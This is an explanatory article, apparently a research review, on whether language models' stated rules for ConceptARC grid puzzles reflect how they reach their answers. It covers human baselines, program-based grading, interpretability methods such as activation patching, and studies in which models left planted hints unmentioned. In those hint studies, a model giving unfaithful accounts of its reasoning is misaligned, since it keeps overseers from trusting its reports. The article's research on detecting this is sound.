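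The researchers call this analysis preliminary because they chose the terms by hand after reading the rules. The models also received rows of digits while the people saw pictures, so each group may simply have described what was in front of it. In the middle-colour puzzle, for example, o3's rule was to return the middle element of the input list, and it gave the element's index. This is an intended rule, but it contains a grid term and no object term. Claude's unintended rule, about sorting the rarest values, also contains a grid term and no object term. The participant's rule, to select the colour in the middle, contains no term from either list. The vocabulary therefore reflects the format of the puzzle as well as the concept a solver used.

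### How secure is the comparison with people?

The rules people stated are unpublished data from the original ConceptARC study. Moskvichev and colleagues gave participants an editor for drawing their answers and up to three attempts at each item. People solved about 91% of the items, averaged over the 16 concepts. Beger and colleagues counted only first attempts because the models had only one, which gives the 73% figure.

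The original study asked people for a rule only after they had produced a correct grid. It recruited 482 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 55 of them because their explanations were empty or nonsensical, but it kept models in the comparison even when they gave bad explanations.

Even among the remaining answers, graders could not classify the rules for 18.8% of the correct grids. Of all correct human grids, 74.0% came with an intended rule, 3.2% with an unintended one and 4.1% with an incorrect one. The often-quoted contrast between 7% for people and 27% for o3 adds up the last two human figures and leaves the unclassified rules out of the count of failures. The result changes with how one treats them:

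| Treatment of unclassified human rules | Correct human grids with an intended rule |
|---|---|
| None were intended | 74.0% |
| Leave them out | 91.1% |
| All were intended | 92.8% |

The comparable figures in text are 72.7% for o3, 72.4% for Gemini and 80.3% for Claude. People score higher than o3 in every row, but in the first row the difference is negligible, and Claude scores higher than people. The first row is an unlikely extreme because it assumes that everyone who wrote an unclear explanation, or none, missed the intended concept. Some participants in an online study may just have been in a hurry. The true figure for people is probably closer to 90%, though the data can't establish that.

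The rules behind people's wrong grids are unknown, so their *c* is very uncertain. If none of the wrong grids and none of the unclassified rules involved the intended concept, people found it on 0.73 × 0.740, or 54%, of the items. If all of them did, the figure is 0.73 × 0.928 + 0.27, or about 95%. o3's 57% falls inside that range. The study therefore supports the claim that people's correct answers rest on intended rules more often than o3's do, but it can't show how people and o3 compare in finding the intended rule overall.

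*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) offers some indirect evidence about wrong answers, using ARC-AGI-1 puzzles instead of ConceptARC. It starts with a program for the target rule and edits it to account for the wrong grids that people produced. The edited programs are often shorter, which suggests that people who answer incorrectly have often inferred a simpler rule than the target. But the method cannot lengthen a program, so it could not have found that people's mistaken rules were more complicated. To control for this, the researchers also fitted programs to correct grids.

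Beger and colleagues accept that no one has tested whether people would also use numerical shortcuts if they saw digits. They reply that they are questioning whether a high score shows humanlike abstraction, as others had inferred from tests that used digits. When o3 saw the puzzles as images, without digits, it stated an intended rule for only 70.0% of its correct grids, about the same as in text. This result is relevant to the objection but doesn't settle it, because o3 could have used Python to turn the images into numbers.

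Expecting a model to find the intended rule is fair only if the examples convey it. At least one person stated that rule on 476 of the 480 items, so the examples are nearly always sufficient for someone. o3 stated it on 412 items in at least one of its text conditions, and the three models together stated it on 454. People had more chances, since nearly every item went to at least eight participants. Mondorf and colleagues asked an independent annotator to name the concept behind each of the newer ConceptARC-100 puzzles, and the annotator chose the intended concept 96.75% of the time.

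Better human data exist for the original ARC puzzles. *H-ARC* contains attempts by more than 1,700 people at 800 of these puzzles, with written descriptions of their solutions and a record of each step they took in the editor. Researchers could use it to compare people and models rule by rule on puzzles harder than those in ConceptARC.

### Newer models and automatic grading

o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 date from 2025, and scores on ARC have since risen sharply. Recent models have nearly exhausted ARC-AGI-1. The share of unintended rules in the 2025 study is therefore no guide to what current models do. Repeating the study with them would not be straightforward either. The ConceptARC puzzles have been public since 2023, so newer models may have trained on them, and sorting thousands of rules by hand takes a long time.

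A rule written as a program is easier to grade than one written as a sentence, because a computer can run it. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked five newer models to write their rule for a puzzle as a Python program, then ran each program on the worked examples, the original test grid and about 300 further grids that followed the same rule. In a separate query, the models produced the output grid in the usual way. The benchmark covers the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and 50 new handmade puzzles called P-ARC. Most models ran at low reasoning effort.

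| Model | ARC-AGI-1, correct grid | ARC-AGI-1, correct program | P-ARC, correct grid | P-ARC, correct program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 79.2% | 45.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 66.8% | 64.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 73.6% | 31.0% | 14.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 17.0% | 10.0% |

On the familiar puzzles, four of the five models produced a correct grid more often than a correct program. On the new ones, all five did, and for four of them the grid was correct at least twice as often. Code that failed to run explains little of this gap, since 84% of the failed programs on ARC-AGI-1 ran but returned a wrong grid. But a program has to work on hundreds of grids and an answer on only one, so the program is harder to get right even for a solver that understands the puzzle. The models may also have done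 better on ARC-AGI-1 because they had seen it before. Claude Opus 4.6 was reportedly trained on those puzzles, and people have published programs that solve them.

The results also give a rough idea of how often a newer model's rule fits everything in a puzzle but fails elsewhere. On ARC-AGI-1, about 80% of GPT-5.4's programs passed the worked examples and the original test grid, and 73.6% also passed the further grids. So about 6% solved the published puzzle with a rule that was too narrow or different from the intended one. For the other models, the gap was between 3 and 7 percentage points. These figures are well below the share of unintended rules in the 2025 study, but they aren't comparable with it because the puzzles and the meaning of "unintended" differ.

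Running a program shows what a rule does, but not which concept it uses. A program that found the inside of a shape by checking one cell at a time would pass automatic grading if it gave the right output on every generated grid, but the people who graded rules by hand in the ConceptARC study would have called it unintended. In effect, automatic grading tests whether a rule generalises, whereas the hand graders judged rules by a human standard.

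The outcome also depends on which new grids the testers generate. In one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid has one grey cell, and its position determines the colour of the whole row. One published generator makes only three-by-three grids, while another, RE-ARC, makes wider ones and divides each row into three regions. Both rules fit the worked examples, but a solver would have little reason to infer the second. When the researchers tested the models' programs on RE-ARC's grids, only about 3% were correct. They attribute the low score to the grids and used the narrower generator for their main results.

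Graders can also accept different wordings of the same rule. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark that asks solvers to describe the analogy behind a grid puzzle, counts different descriptions as plausible if they reflect the same intended rule, but it allows only one output grid. When the examples fit several rules, the designers chose the one they thought people would find most natural, so the answer key includes a human standard.

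PotARCin uses four tests of the rule besides the program: the model has to judge whether five pairs of grids follow the rule, make up a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work out an input from its output. On ARC-AGI-1, the models passed all five tests on between 20.6% and 58.2% of attempts, far below their accuracy on output grids. Much of that drop comes from small failure rates adding up over five tests. If GPT-5.4's failures were independent, its success rates on the individual tests would lead it to pass all five on 34.0% of attempts, but it passed all five on 46.6%.

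The researchers also report that models frequently contradict a rule they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer on another test was wrong, the program agreed with the answer only 21.1% of the time on ARC-AGI-1. That figure is weak evidence, because a correct program will nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. A more informative measure is how often a model went wrong after writing a program that passed the worked examples and the test grid. By the paper's counts, GPT-5.4 misjudged about 3% of the pairs in such cases, and MiniMax about 17%. Models failed more often when they had to make up a new pair, with rates between 7% for Gemini and 22% for MiniMax. On P-ARC, Claude failed to make a valid pair in 25 of 60 such cases. Each query started afresh, so the model may have inferred a different rule the second time or misapplied the same one.

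## Whether a stated rule reports the process behind the answer

A model's stated rule can have three properties, and it can have any one of them without the others. The rule is correct if it fits the worked examples. It agrees with the model's answer if following it gives the same grid the model gave. It is *faithful* if it describes the process that produced that grid.

The graders in the ConceptARC study judged whether the models' stated rules were correct, and Beger and colleagues also checked whether each rule matched the model's output grid. For text tasks, the two matched in 98.1% of o3's responses, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's, excluding responses with an unclear rule or an unusable grid. The figures for images were similar. The researchers call the rules "reasonable proxies" for the models' reasoning, though they accept that faithfulness isn't guaranteed.

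High agreement between stated rules and grids is weak evidence of faithfulness because many rules can produce the same grid. If Claude had solved the middle-colour puzzle by position and then stated its rule about the rarest values, which gives the same answer, the graders would still have recorded agreement. The prompt asked for the rule before the grid, but the models wrote a chain of thought before either, so they could have settled on the grid before stating the rule.

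If a stated rule doesn't produce the model's grid, it can't be the whole explanation for that grid, unless the model misapplied the rule. But existing tests of faithfulness often check only whether the stated explanation and the answer agree. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites the objection that these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally.

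### Verbal reports in people

Psychologists have long argued about the same problem in people. *Telling more than we can know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements and offer a plausible explanation instead. In one of their studies, shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the rightmost pair, but none gave its position as a reason.

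In *Protocol Analysis*, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report their thoughts fairly reliably during a task, as in a think-aloud protocol, but may guess when asked afterwards to explain their behaviour. A chain of thought looks more like thinking aloud, while the ConceptARC rules are closer to explanations given afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because a model takes its own chain of thought as input, so the text can help produce the answer as well as describe it.

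### Planting a cause and looking for it in the explanation

Researchers can test faithfulness directly if they know something that caused an answer, and one way to know is to plant the cause. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language models don't always say what they think* (2023), for example by adding an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), such additions systematically changed the models' answers, but the models didn't mention them in their chains of thought.

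Chen, Benton and colleagues extended the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model acknowledged a hint that had influenced its answer. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

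Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters are available to download, on 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to that option. The table shows the results for the five hints that added text. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought acknowledged them.

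| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% |

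Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7% of influential hints, with rates ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's rate was only weakly related to the number of parameters it used per token.

Some of the switches may have been coincidences, in which case there was nothing to acknowledge. The sixth hint only moved the wrong option to first place, and models switched to it in 186 of 5,976 runs. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were also coincidences, the acknowledgement rate for the rest could be as high as 50%, which would still be the lowest rate in the table.

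The percentages also depend heavily on the judging method. A combination of keyword rules and three other language models found acknowledgements in 82.6% of the same responses. This method ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 models, while Claude ranked it seventh. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the difference. These studies show that models often omit a cause, but they don't give a dependable rate.

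Models can mention a hint in their chain of thought but not in their final answer, which matters for ConceptARC because its rules were part of the final answer. In a rough keyword count, models mentioned influential hints about 87.5% of the time in their chains of thought but only 28.6% in their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but the models might have left out their reasons because the prompt asked them only to select one option. The ConceptARC prompt did ask for a rule, but a researcher who reads only the final answer may still miss a cause that appears in the chain of thought.

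All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, but the shortcuts that threaten a test's validity lead to right ones. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If other models behave the same way, they will rarely report the cues that lead them to correct answers.

Models can also give unfaithful explanations when no one has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions on ordinary test questions. For example, a model might answer "yes" to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?" and support each answer with a different line of reasoning. Reasoning models were generally more faithful, but not entirely.

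### Evidence that models can report what drives their choices

Studies with hints test whether a model mentions a cause without being asked about it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report causes when asked. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices by 100 imaginary decision-makers. One of these was Macbeth, who was always choosing between flats. Each pair of options differed on five attributes, such as ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight *w* between −100 and 100. The decision-maker preferred the option with the higher total

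*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>5</sub>*x*<sub>5</sub>,

where each *x* is the option's value on one attribute. The training examples showed the choices but never the weights.

The researchers estimated the weights a model was using from its new choices, then asked the model to report its weights in separate conversations that didn't include those choices. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge of what people like can't explain the result.

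A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights. After the models were trained further on accurate reports for half of the decision-makers, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also became more accurate for preferences the researchers had not trained into the models. Plunkett and colleagues note that the highest correlation found in people is about 0.80.

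The study does not claim that the models introspected. Learning to make the choices may also have taught them to describe those choices. An accurate report would be useful for procedural validity either way. But these reports concern lasting preferences learned from many examples, whereas a model solving a ConceptARC puzzle has to find a rule on the spot. The study shows that a model's account of itself can contain information about the causes of its choices, but it does not show how much of this information is in the rules that models state for ConceptARC puzzles.

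### Stating a rule and using it

A model may be able to state a rule but not apply it. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, asked GPT-4 to infer rules from examples and had a conventional program apply them to new cases. One dataset, MiniSCAN, gave 14 examples of commands translated into sequences of actions. The program, using GPT-4's rules, translated every new command correctly in more than 80% of the tasks, but GPT-4 did so in almost none when it applied the rules itself.

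When GPT-4 translated the commands without first stating a rule, it got 61.7% of the individual translations right but never got a whole task right. It probably didn't produce the correct translations by following the rules it could state, because it applied those rules so poorly.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *MIRAGE*, found the opposite gap, in which models answer new cases correctly but fail to state the rule. Their puzzles transform lists of numbers, for example by turning [*A*, *B*, *C*] into [*B* + *C*, *B* + *C*, *C*]. Given five examples with three numbers each, GPT-4o stated the right rule 41% of the time but transformed a new list correctly 68% of the time. If both figures come from the same puzzles, it answered at least 27% of them correctly without stating the right rule. Those make up about two-fifths of its correct answers.

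The models seemed to rely on examples that resembled the new list. Under the rule above, [3, 3, 7] becomes [10, 10, 7] and [3, 4, 7] becomes [11, 11, 7], so these similar lists have similar answers. In a version with five numbers per list, GPT-4o's accuracy was 84% when every number in the examples was within 1 of the matching number in the new list, 49% when none of them was, and 66% with random examples. A solver that had found the general rule shouldn't need such close examples.

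Putting a rule into words may also be harder than following it, just as many people can speak grammatically but can't state the rules of grammar. Li and colleagues tried to address this by making one example break the rule, which reduced accuracy by broadly similar proportions on both tasks. That makes lucky guessing a less likely explanation for the gap, but it doesn't show that the two tasks are equally hard.

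A model may also state a wrong rule because several rules fit the examples. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) ruled this out in *Beyond Prediction* by giving models 100 or 200 examples and checking that only one concept of the permitted kind fitted them. Such a concept might be "the second attribute is high and the fifth is low or medium". Four open-weight models still often predicted new cases accurately while describing the concept badly. Their descriptions tended to include irrelevant attributes and allow too many levels of the relevant ones. Reasoning before answering did not reliably improve these descriptions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

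Other results show a closer connection between stating rules and using them. In *Multimodal In-Context Learning with Explicit Rule Induction* (2026), models that stated more accurate rules also answered more questions correctly. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), which uses text games, found a correlation of 0.54 between how well models stated the rules and how efficiently they completed the tasks, compared with 0.85 for people. Both results are consistent with models using the rules they state. But a stronger model might be better at both stating rules and solving tasks for separate reasons, so comparisons between models can't show what produced any one answer.

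Errors in applying rules have become less common in newer models. *L0-Reasoning Bench* (Sun, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) asked models to work through simple computer programs line by line, for an average of about 126 steps. GPT-4o got the whole sequence right 76.4% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning did so 95.1% of the time. If every program had the average length and errors were independent, this would be about one error in 470 steps for GPT-4o and one in 2,500 for Claude.

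In *AuDiR* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 29.3% of 201 questions about audio correctly without help. It answered another 10.0% correctly when given the rule, and the rest when also given a description of what it should have heard. An inability to apply the rule therefore need not explain any of its errors. By contrast, *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gave the older Llama-3.1-70B a procedure for checking whether every number in a list was positive, and the model's accuracy still collapsed on long lists.

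As models get better at applying rules, a mismatch between a model's stated rule and its answer becomes stronger evidence that something other than that rule produced the answer. Mismatches still occur in newer models. For example, GPT-5.4 misjudged a few pairs of grids after writing a working program for the puzzle.

### Judging a proof and justifying the judgement

Formal proofs let researchers check a model's reasons as strictly as its answers. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on writing, checking and completing proofs in a simple notation. A program checked the proofs the models wrote and identified the first serious error.

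Judging a proof correctly is easier than justifying the judgement. Suppose a proof has the premises "if it has rained, the street is wet" and "the street is wet", and concludes "it has rained". A model might correctly call the proof invalid but say that the first premise is wrong, when the error is in the last step. A test that scored only the verdict would give the model full marks, and guessing would earn half marks on average if half of the proofs were invalid. A good justification has to identify the faulty step and explain why it doesn't follow.

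Arkoudas and Batzoglou report that models often contradicted themselves in their explanations or reversed their verdict partway through an answer. Models also made faulty inferences in their proofs that they rejected when shown the same inferences separately. Arkoudas and Batzoglou devised an Epistemic Stability Index to measure how consistent a model's proofs are with its separate judgements, and found high instability even in the strongest models. A model's verdict on an inference therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will avoid that inference in its own work.

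A valid proof supports its conclusion however its writer found it. If a test is meant to measure only whether a model can produce valid proofs, a program that checks every step provides most of the evidence needed. But the check doesn't show whether the model found the proof by working through those steps or wrote them after finding it some other way.

### Predicting new answers from the stated rule

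A stronger check is to use a model's stated rule to predict its answers to new questions. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) proposed such a measure, counterfactual simulatability. It includes both how often the predictions are right and how wide a range of questions the explanation covers.

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, its explanation predicted its behaviour poorly, even though both answers were right.

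A reader might also predict the model's answers from general knowledge, without any help from the explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) therefore has a predictor guess the model's new answer twice, first without the explanation and then with it. The value of the explanation is the improvement:

uplift = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar comparison with both people and language models as predictors.

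In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two Qwen models explained their own unusual behaviour or mistakes, and five other models, ranging from the small Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted what would happen if the prompt changed. The explanations did not make the predictions more accurate. After the Qwen models were trained to explain themselves better, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong. A lack of improvement doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, since the original conversation may already have contained the information the predictors needed. A drop in a strong predictor's accuracy is a clearer sign that the explanation is bad.

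As with altered test items, the most useful new inputs are those for which the stated rule and a rival rule give different answers. One example is the row 5 2 7 in the middle-colour puzzle, where Claude's stated rule gives 5 and the intended rule gives 2. If Claude applies whichever rule it uses correctly 95% of the time, an answer of 5 is at least 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely under its stated rule as under the intended one.

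Researchers should present the new row in a fresh conversation with the same worked examples, because a model that can see its earlier rule might follow it now even if it hadn't before. But in a fresh conversation, the model may infer a different rule, as the ConceptARC models often did between runs. Researchers would need to repeat the test and compare how often the model states each rule with how often its new answers follow that rule. In ConceptARC, they could use the rule stated for one of a task's three test grids to predict the model's answers to the other two, wherever rival rules would give different answers.

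A failed prediction could have several causes. If Claude answered 2 for the row 5 2 7, it might have used the intended rule all along or found it only on the second run. If it answered 7, which neither rule gives, it might have misapplied one of them or used a third rule. One failure isn't enough to tell which happened, but repeated answers that follow the same rival rule would be good evidence against the stated one.

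Even a long run of successful predictions shows only that a model behaves as if it followed its stated rule on the inputs tested.

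## How experiments on a model's internals tell two processes apart

Two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small networks, each with four noisy on-off units. In one, the units feed back into each other, and in the other, the signal passes along a chain. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, the two networks behave identically, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. But recording one unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct network after about 17 trials.

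Researchers can do the same with a language model if they have its parameters. They can save any number the model computes on the way to an answer, change it and rerun the rest of the computation.

### What there is to examine

A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to each token's vector, and the running total after a given layer is the token's *hidden state*. The layers contain *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and *neurons*, which each compute a single number from one token's vector. All of these internal values are called *activations*. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a score, or *logit*, for every token that could come next, with higher logits giving higher probabilities.

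A hidden state is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the vector. A *direction* in this space is a set of weights, one for each dimension. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the state's position along that direction. For a hidden state of two numbers, (3, 1), and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the position is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. High-level concepts often behave roughly like directions, according to *How are linear representations learned?* (2026). For example, hidden states for shapes inside a frame might lie further along some direction than those for shapes outside it.

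### Which puzzles have similar hidden states

Representation analysis looks for patterns in these vectors without changing them. Mondorf and colleagues, who had found that Qwen3.5-27B rarely solved all ten test grids of a ConceptARC-100 puzzle, used this method to study how the model represents the puzzles. They took the hidden state at the end of the third worked example, when the model has the information it needs to infer the rule. For each puzzle, they averaged this state over eight different sets of examples.

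Every puzzle has four labels, taken from the program that generated it. To see which labels matter to the model, the researchers calculated a *separation probability*, the chance that two puzzles with the same label lie closer together than two with different labels. If puzzles *i* and *j* share a label and *k* has another, this is

*P*(*d*(*i*, *j*) < *d*(*i*, *k*)),

where the distance *d* is small when two vectors point in similar directions. A label that had nothing to do with the hidden states would score 50%. In the early layers, puzzles grouped mainly by layout. Grouping by action was strongest at layer 39, where the figures were as follows.

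| Label | What it describes | Separation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the rule does to the chosen objects, such as recolouring or moving them | 73.4% |
| Concept | Which of the 16 ConceptARC concepts the puzzle tests | 64.5% |
| Layout | How the input grid is arranged | 62.5% |
| Selector | Which objects the rule applies to | 57.7% |

Puzzles with the same action may also look alike, so the researchers compared only puzzles with the same layout and similar visible features, such as grid size, colours and the number of cells that change. The figure for action fell only to 71.6%. The same calculation on the visible features alone gave about 60%. Three other models also grouped puzzles by action in their later layers, with peaks between 68% and 70%.

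Mondorf and colleagues conclude that models form abstractions of operations that carry over between quite different puzzles. One would not expect this from a model that only matched surface patterns. But half of the concepts that ConceptARC tests, such as inside and outside, determine which objects the rule applies to. The selector label, which covers this choice, had the lowest score of the four labels.

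Grouping by operation also can't separate the intended rule from many shortcuts. In the inside-and-outside puzzle described earlier, Gemini's unintended rule recoloured magenta cells black, just as the intended rule does. A model could represent both rules as recolouring and still choose the cells in the wrong way. Averaging over eight sets of examples may also remove traces of a shortcut that fits only one set.

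The model may still represent the concepts despite the low score for selectors. Distances depend on the whole vector, so a concept that occupies only a few directions would hardly affect them. The researchers also recorded the hidden state before the model began its chain of thought, and the model may identify which objects matter only while writing it. They call the link between these groupings and the model's behaviour correlational, because they haven't shown that the model uses the groupings to answer.

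The same problem affects *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a feature from a model's hidden states. A probe might correctly report the colour in the middle of a row even if the model had answered by sorting the rarest values, because the position of each digit is part of the input. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) warns that a feature can be read accurately along a direction in the hidden states even if the computation never uses it. As a control, it proposes fitting other directions to shuffled labels. If the model uses the feature, changing the hidden state along the real direction should affect the output more than changing it along the shuffled-label directions.

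### Removing a component

Causal methods test how changing an activation affects the output. In *ablation*, researchers replace a component's activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs. If the model can no longer answer, the component was doing something necessary for answering.

An ablation result doesn't show what the removed component was doing. When a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", its activations also encode that the text is in English and states a fact about a place. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that ablation affects the answer if any of this information matters to it. In a grid puzzle, removing an attention head that helps the model keep track of rows could disrupt both the intended rule and a shortcut.

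Ablation can also make an important component look minor. Some models have backup heads, which do little until another head fails and then take over part of its work. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablation would show only about 30% of what the original component normally contributes.

### Copying activations between runs

*Activation patching* is more selective. Instead of deleting a value, researchers replace it with the value from a run on a slightly different prompt. In its basic form, it takes three runs:

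1. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and save its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on "The Louvre is in". This is the corrupted run, although nothing is wrong with the prompt.
3. Repeat the second run, but overwrite one set of activations with those saved from the first.

If the third run answers "Rome", the copied activations were enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. Researchers usually repeat this for many layers and tokens. To compare the results, they can calculate

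normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Each term is the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris" in that run. If the values were 5 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 3 in the patched run, the effect would be (3 + 3)/(5 + 3) = 0.75. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean run's value. The scale is different in *reward-lens* (2026), a toolkit for models that score other models' answers, where 1 means the patch removed the model's preference.

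Researchers can also copy activations in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, to see which are necessary for the clean answer. The two directions can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with an output that depends on two components, A and B.

| How the output depends on A and B | Copy A from clean to corrupted | Copy A from corrupted to clean |
|---|---|---|
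| It needs both | No effect | Breaks the answer |
| Either is enough | Restores the answer | No effect |

A researcher who tried only one direction could therefore conclude that A plays no part.

A patch can reveal only the components that handle what differs between the prompts. If both prompts name a landmark in English, patching will show where the model represents the landmark but not where it represents the language. To locate the language representation, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest copying from an Italian version of the same sentence. Researchers can use this selectivity to compare a shortcut with the intended rule by choosing two grids that differ only in the feature one of the rules depends on.

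### Testing a whole algorithm

Patching one component at a time shows where information travels but not how the model combines it. *Causal abstraction* tests a complete proposal about the steps of a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to explain what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The network's internal states must translate into the algorithm's variables, and changing a state must have the same effect as changing the matching variable. In symbols,

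τ(Run(*L*<sub>*i*</sub>)) = Run(*H*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub>).

Here *L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm, *i* is a change to the network, ω(*i*) is the matching change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's.

One of their examples is an algorithm that takes four binary digits. It checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, then answers "yes" if both checks give the same result. Another algorithm could count the ones and answer "yes" if the total is even. The two algorithms agree on all 16 possible inputs, so no test of the answers alone could tell them apart.

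An *interchange intervention* can tell the two algorithms apart. It sets a variable to the value it would have had for another input, which in a network amounts to activation patching. Take the inputs 0000 and 1010, for which both algorithms answer "yes". In 1010, the last two digits don't match. If the network compares pairs, copying its value for the last pair from the run on 1010 into the run on 0000 should change the answer to "no", which neither input gets on its own, because the first pair still matches. If the network counts, copying its total number of 1s should leave the answer at "yes", because 0 and 2 are both even.

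Researchers repeat such swaps over many pairs of inputs and measure the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. This share is called *interchange intervention accuracy*. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so a method called distributed alignment search trains a map to find the directions that encode it, then swaps values along those directions.

### Two rules for choosing a shape

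Suppose the answer to a puzzle is the colour of one of two shapes, and the worked examples fit both "choose the top shape" and "choose the larger shape". In the test grid, a red shape of six cells is above a blue shape of two cells. Both rules give red, so a correct answer doesn't show which rule the model used.

A researcher could make two more grids, one with the shapes' positions swapped and one with their sizes swapped. On each new grid, the rules give different answers. If earlier experiments have shown where the model stores information about position and size, the researcher could copy either the position or the size information from the run on a new grid into the run on the original grid.

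| New grid | Information copied | Answer if the model chooses the top shape | Answer if it chooses the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (2 cells) above red (6 cells) | Position | Blue | Red |
| Red (2 cells) above blue (6 cells) | Size | Red | Blue |

The model's unpatched answers to the new grids would already distinguish the rules, but the model might have found a different rule for each grid. The patches test which feature decided the answer in the original run. Both patches are necessary, because an answer that stays red could mean that the researcher copied the wrong activations. That mistake is less likely if one patch changes the answer and the other doesn't, especially if the researcher has checked that the second patch changes the answer in a puzzle where its feature matters.

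The patch must also come early enough in the computation. By the later layers, the activations from the new grid may already encode the answer blue, and copying them would make the model answer blue however it had been solving the original grid. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem with an imaginary neuron that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Copying the neuron's value is enough to restore the answer, although that value comes from earlier components that the patch doesn't change. Using green and yellow shapes in the new grids would help to detect a copied answer, because the model would name a colour that isn't in the original grid.

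### How patching can mislead

A patched run combines activations from two inputs, which can put the network into a state it would never reach without patching. Its response to that state may be weak evidence of how it normally works. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt put the network into such a state. It also found that changing the corruption method or the measure could change an experiment's conclusions.

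Patching along a direction can also activate a pathway that is normally dormant. Makelov and colleagues argued that this creates the illusion of having found the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found this way can still predict and control what the model does. Their reply is reasonable if the goal is to steer a model, but it is weaker for procedural validity, which depends on the process that actually produced the answer.

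*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can connect unrelated features and produce what looks like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its tests, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

### When several explanations fit

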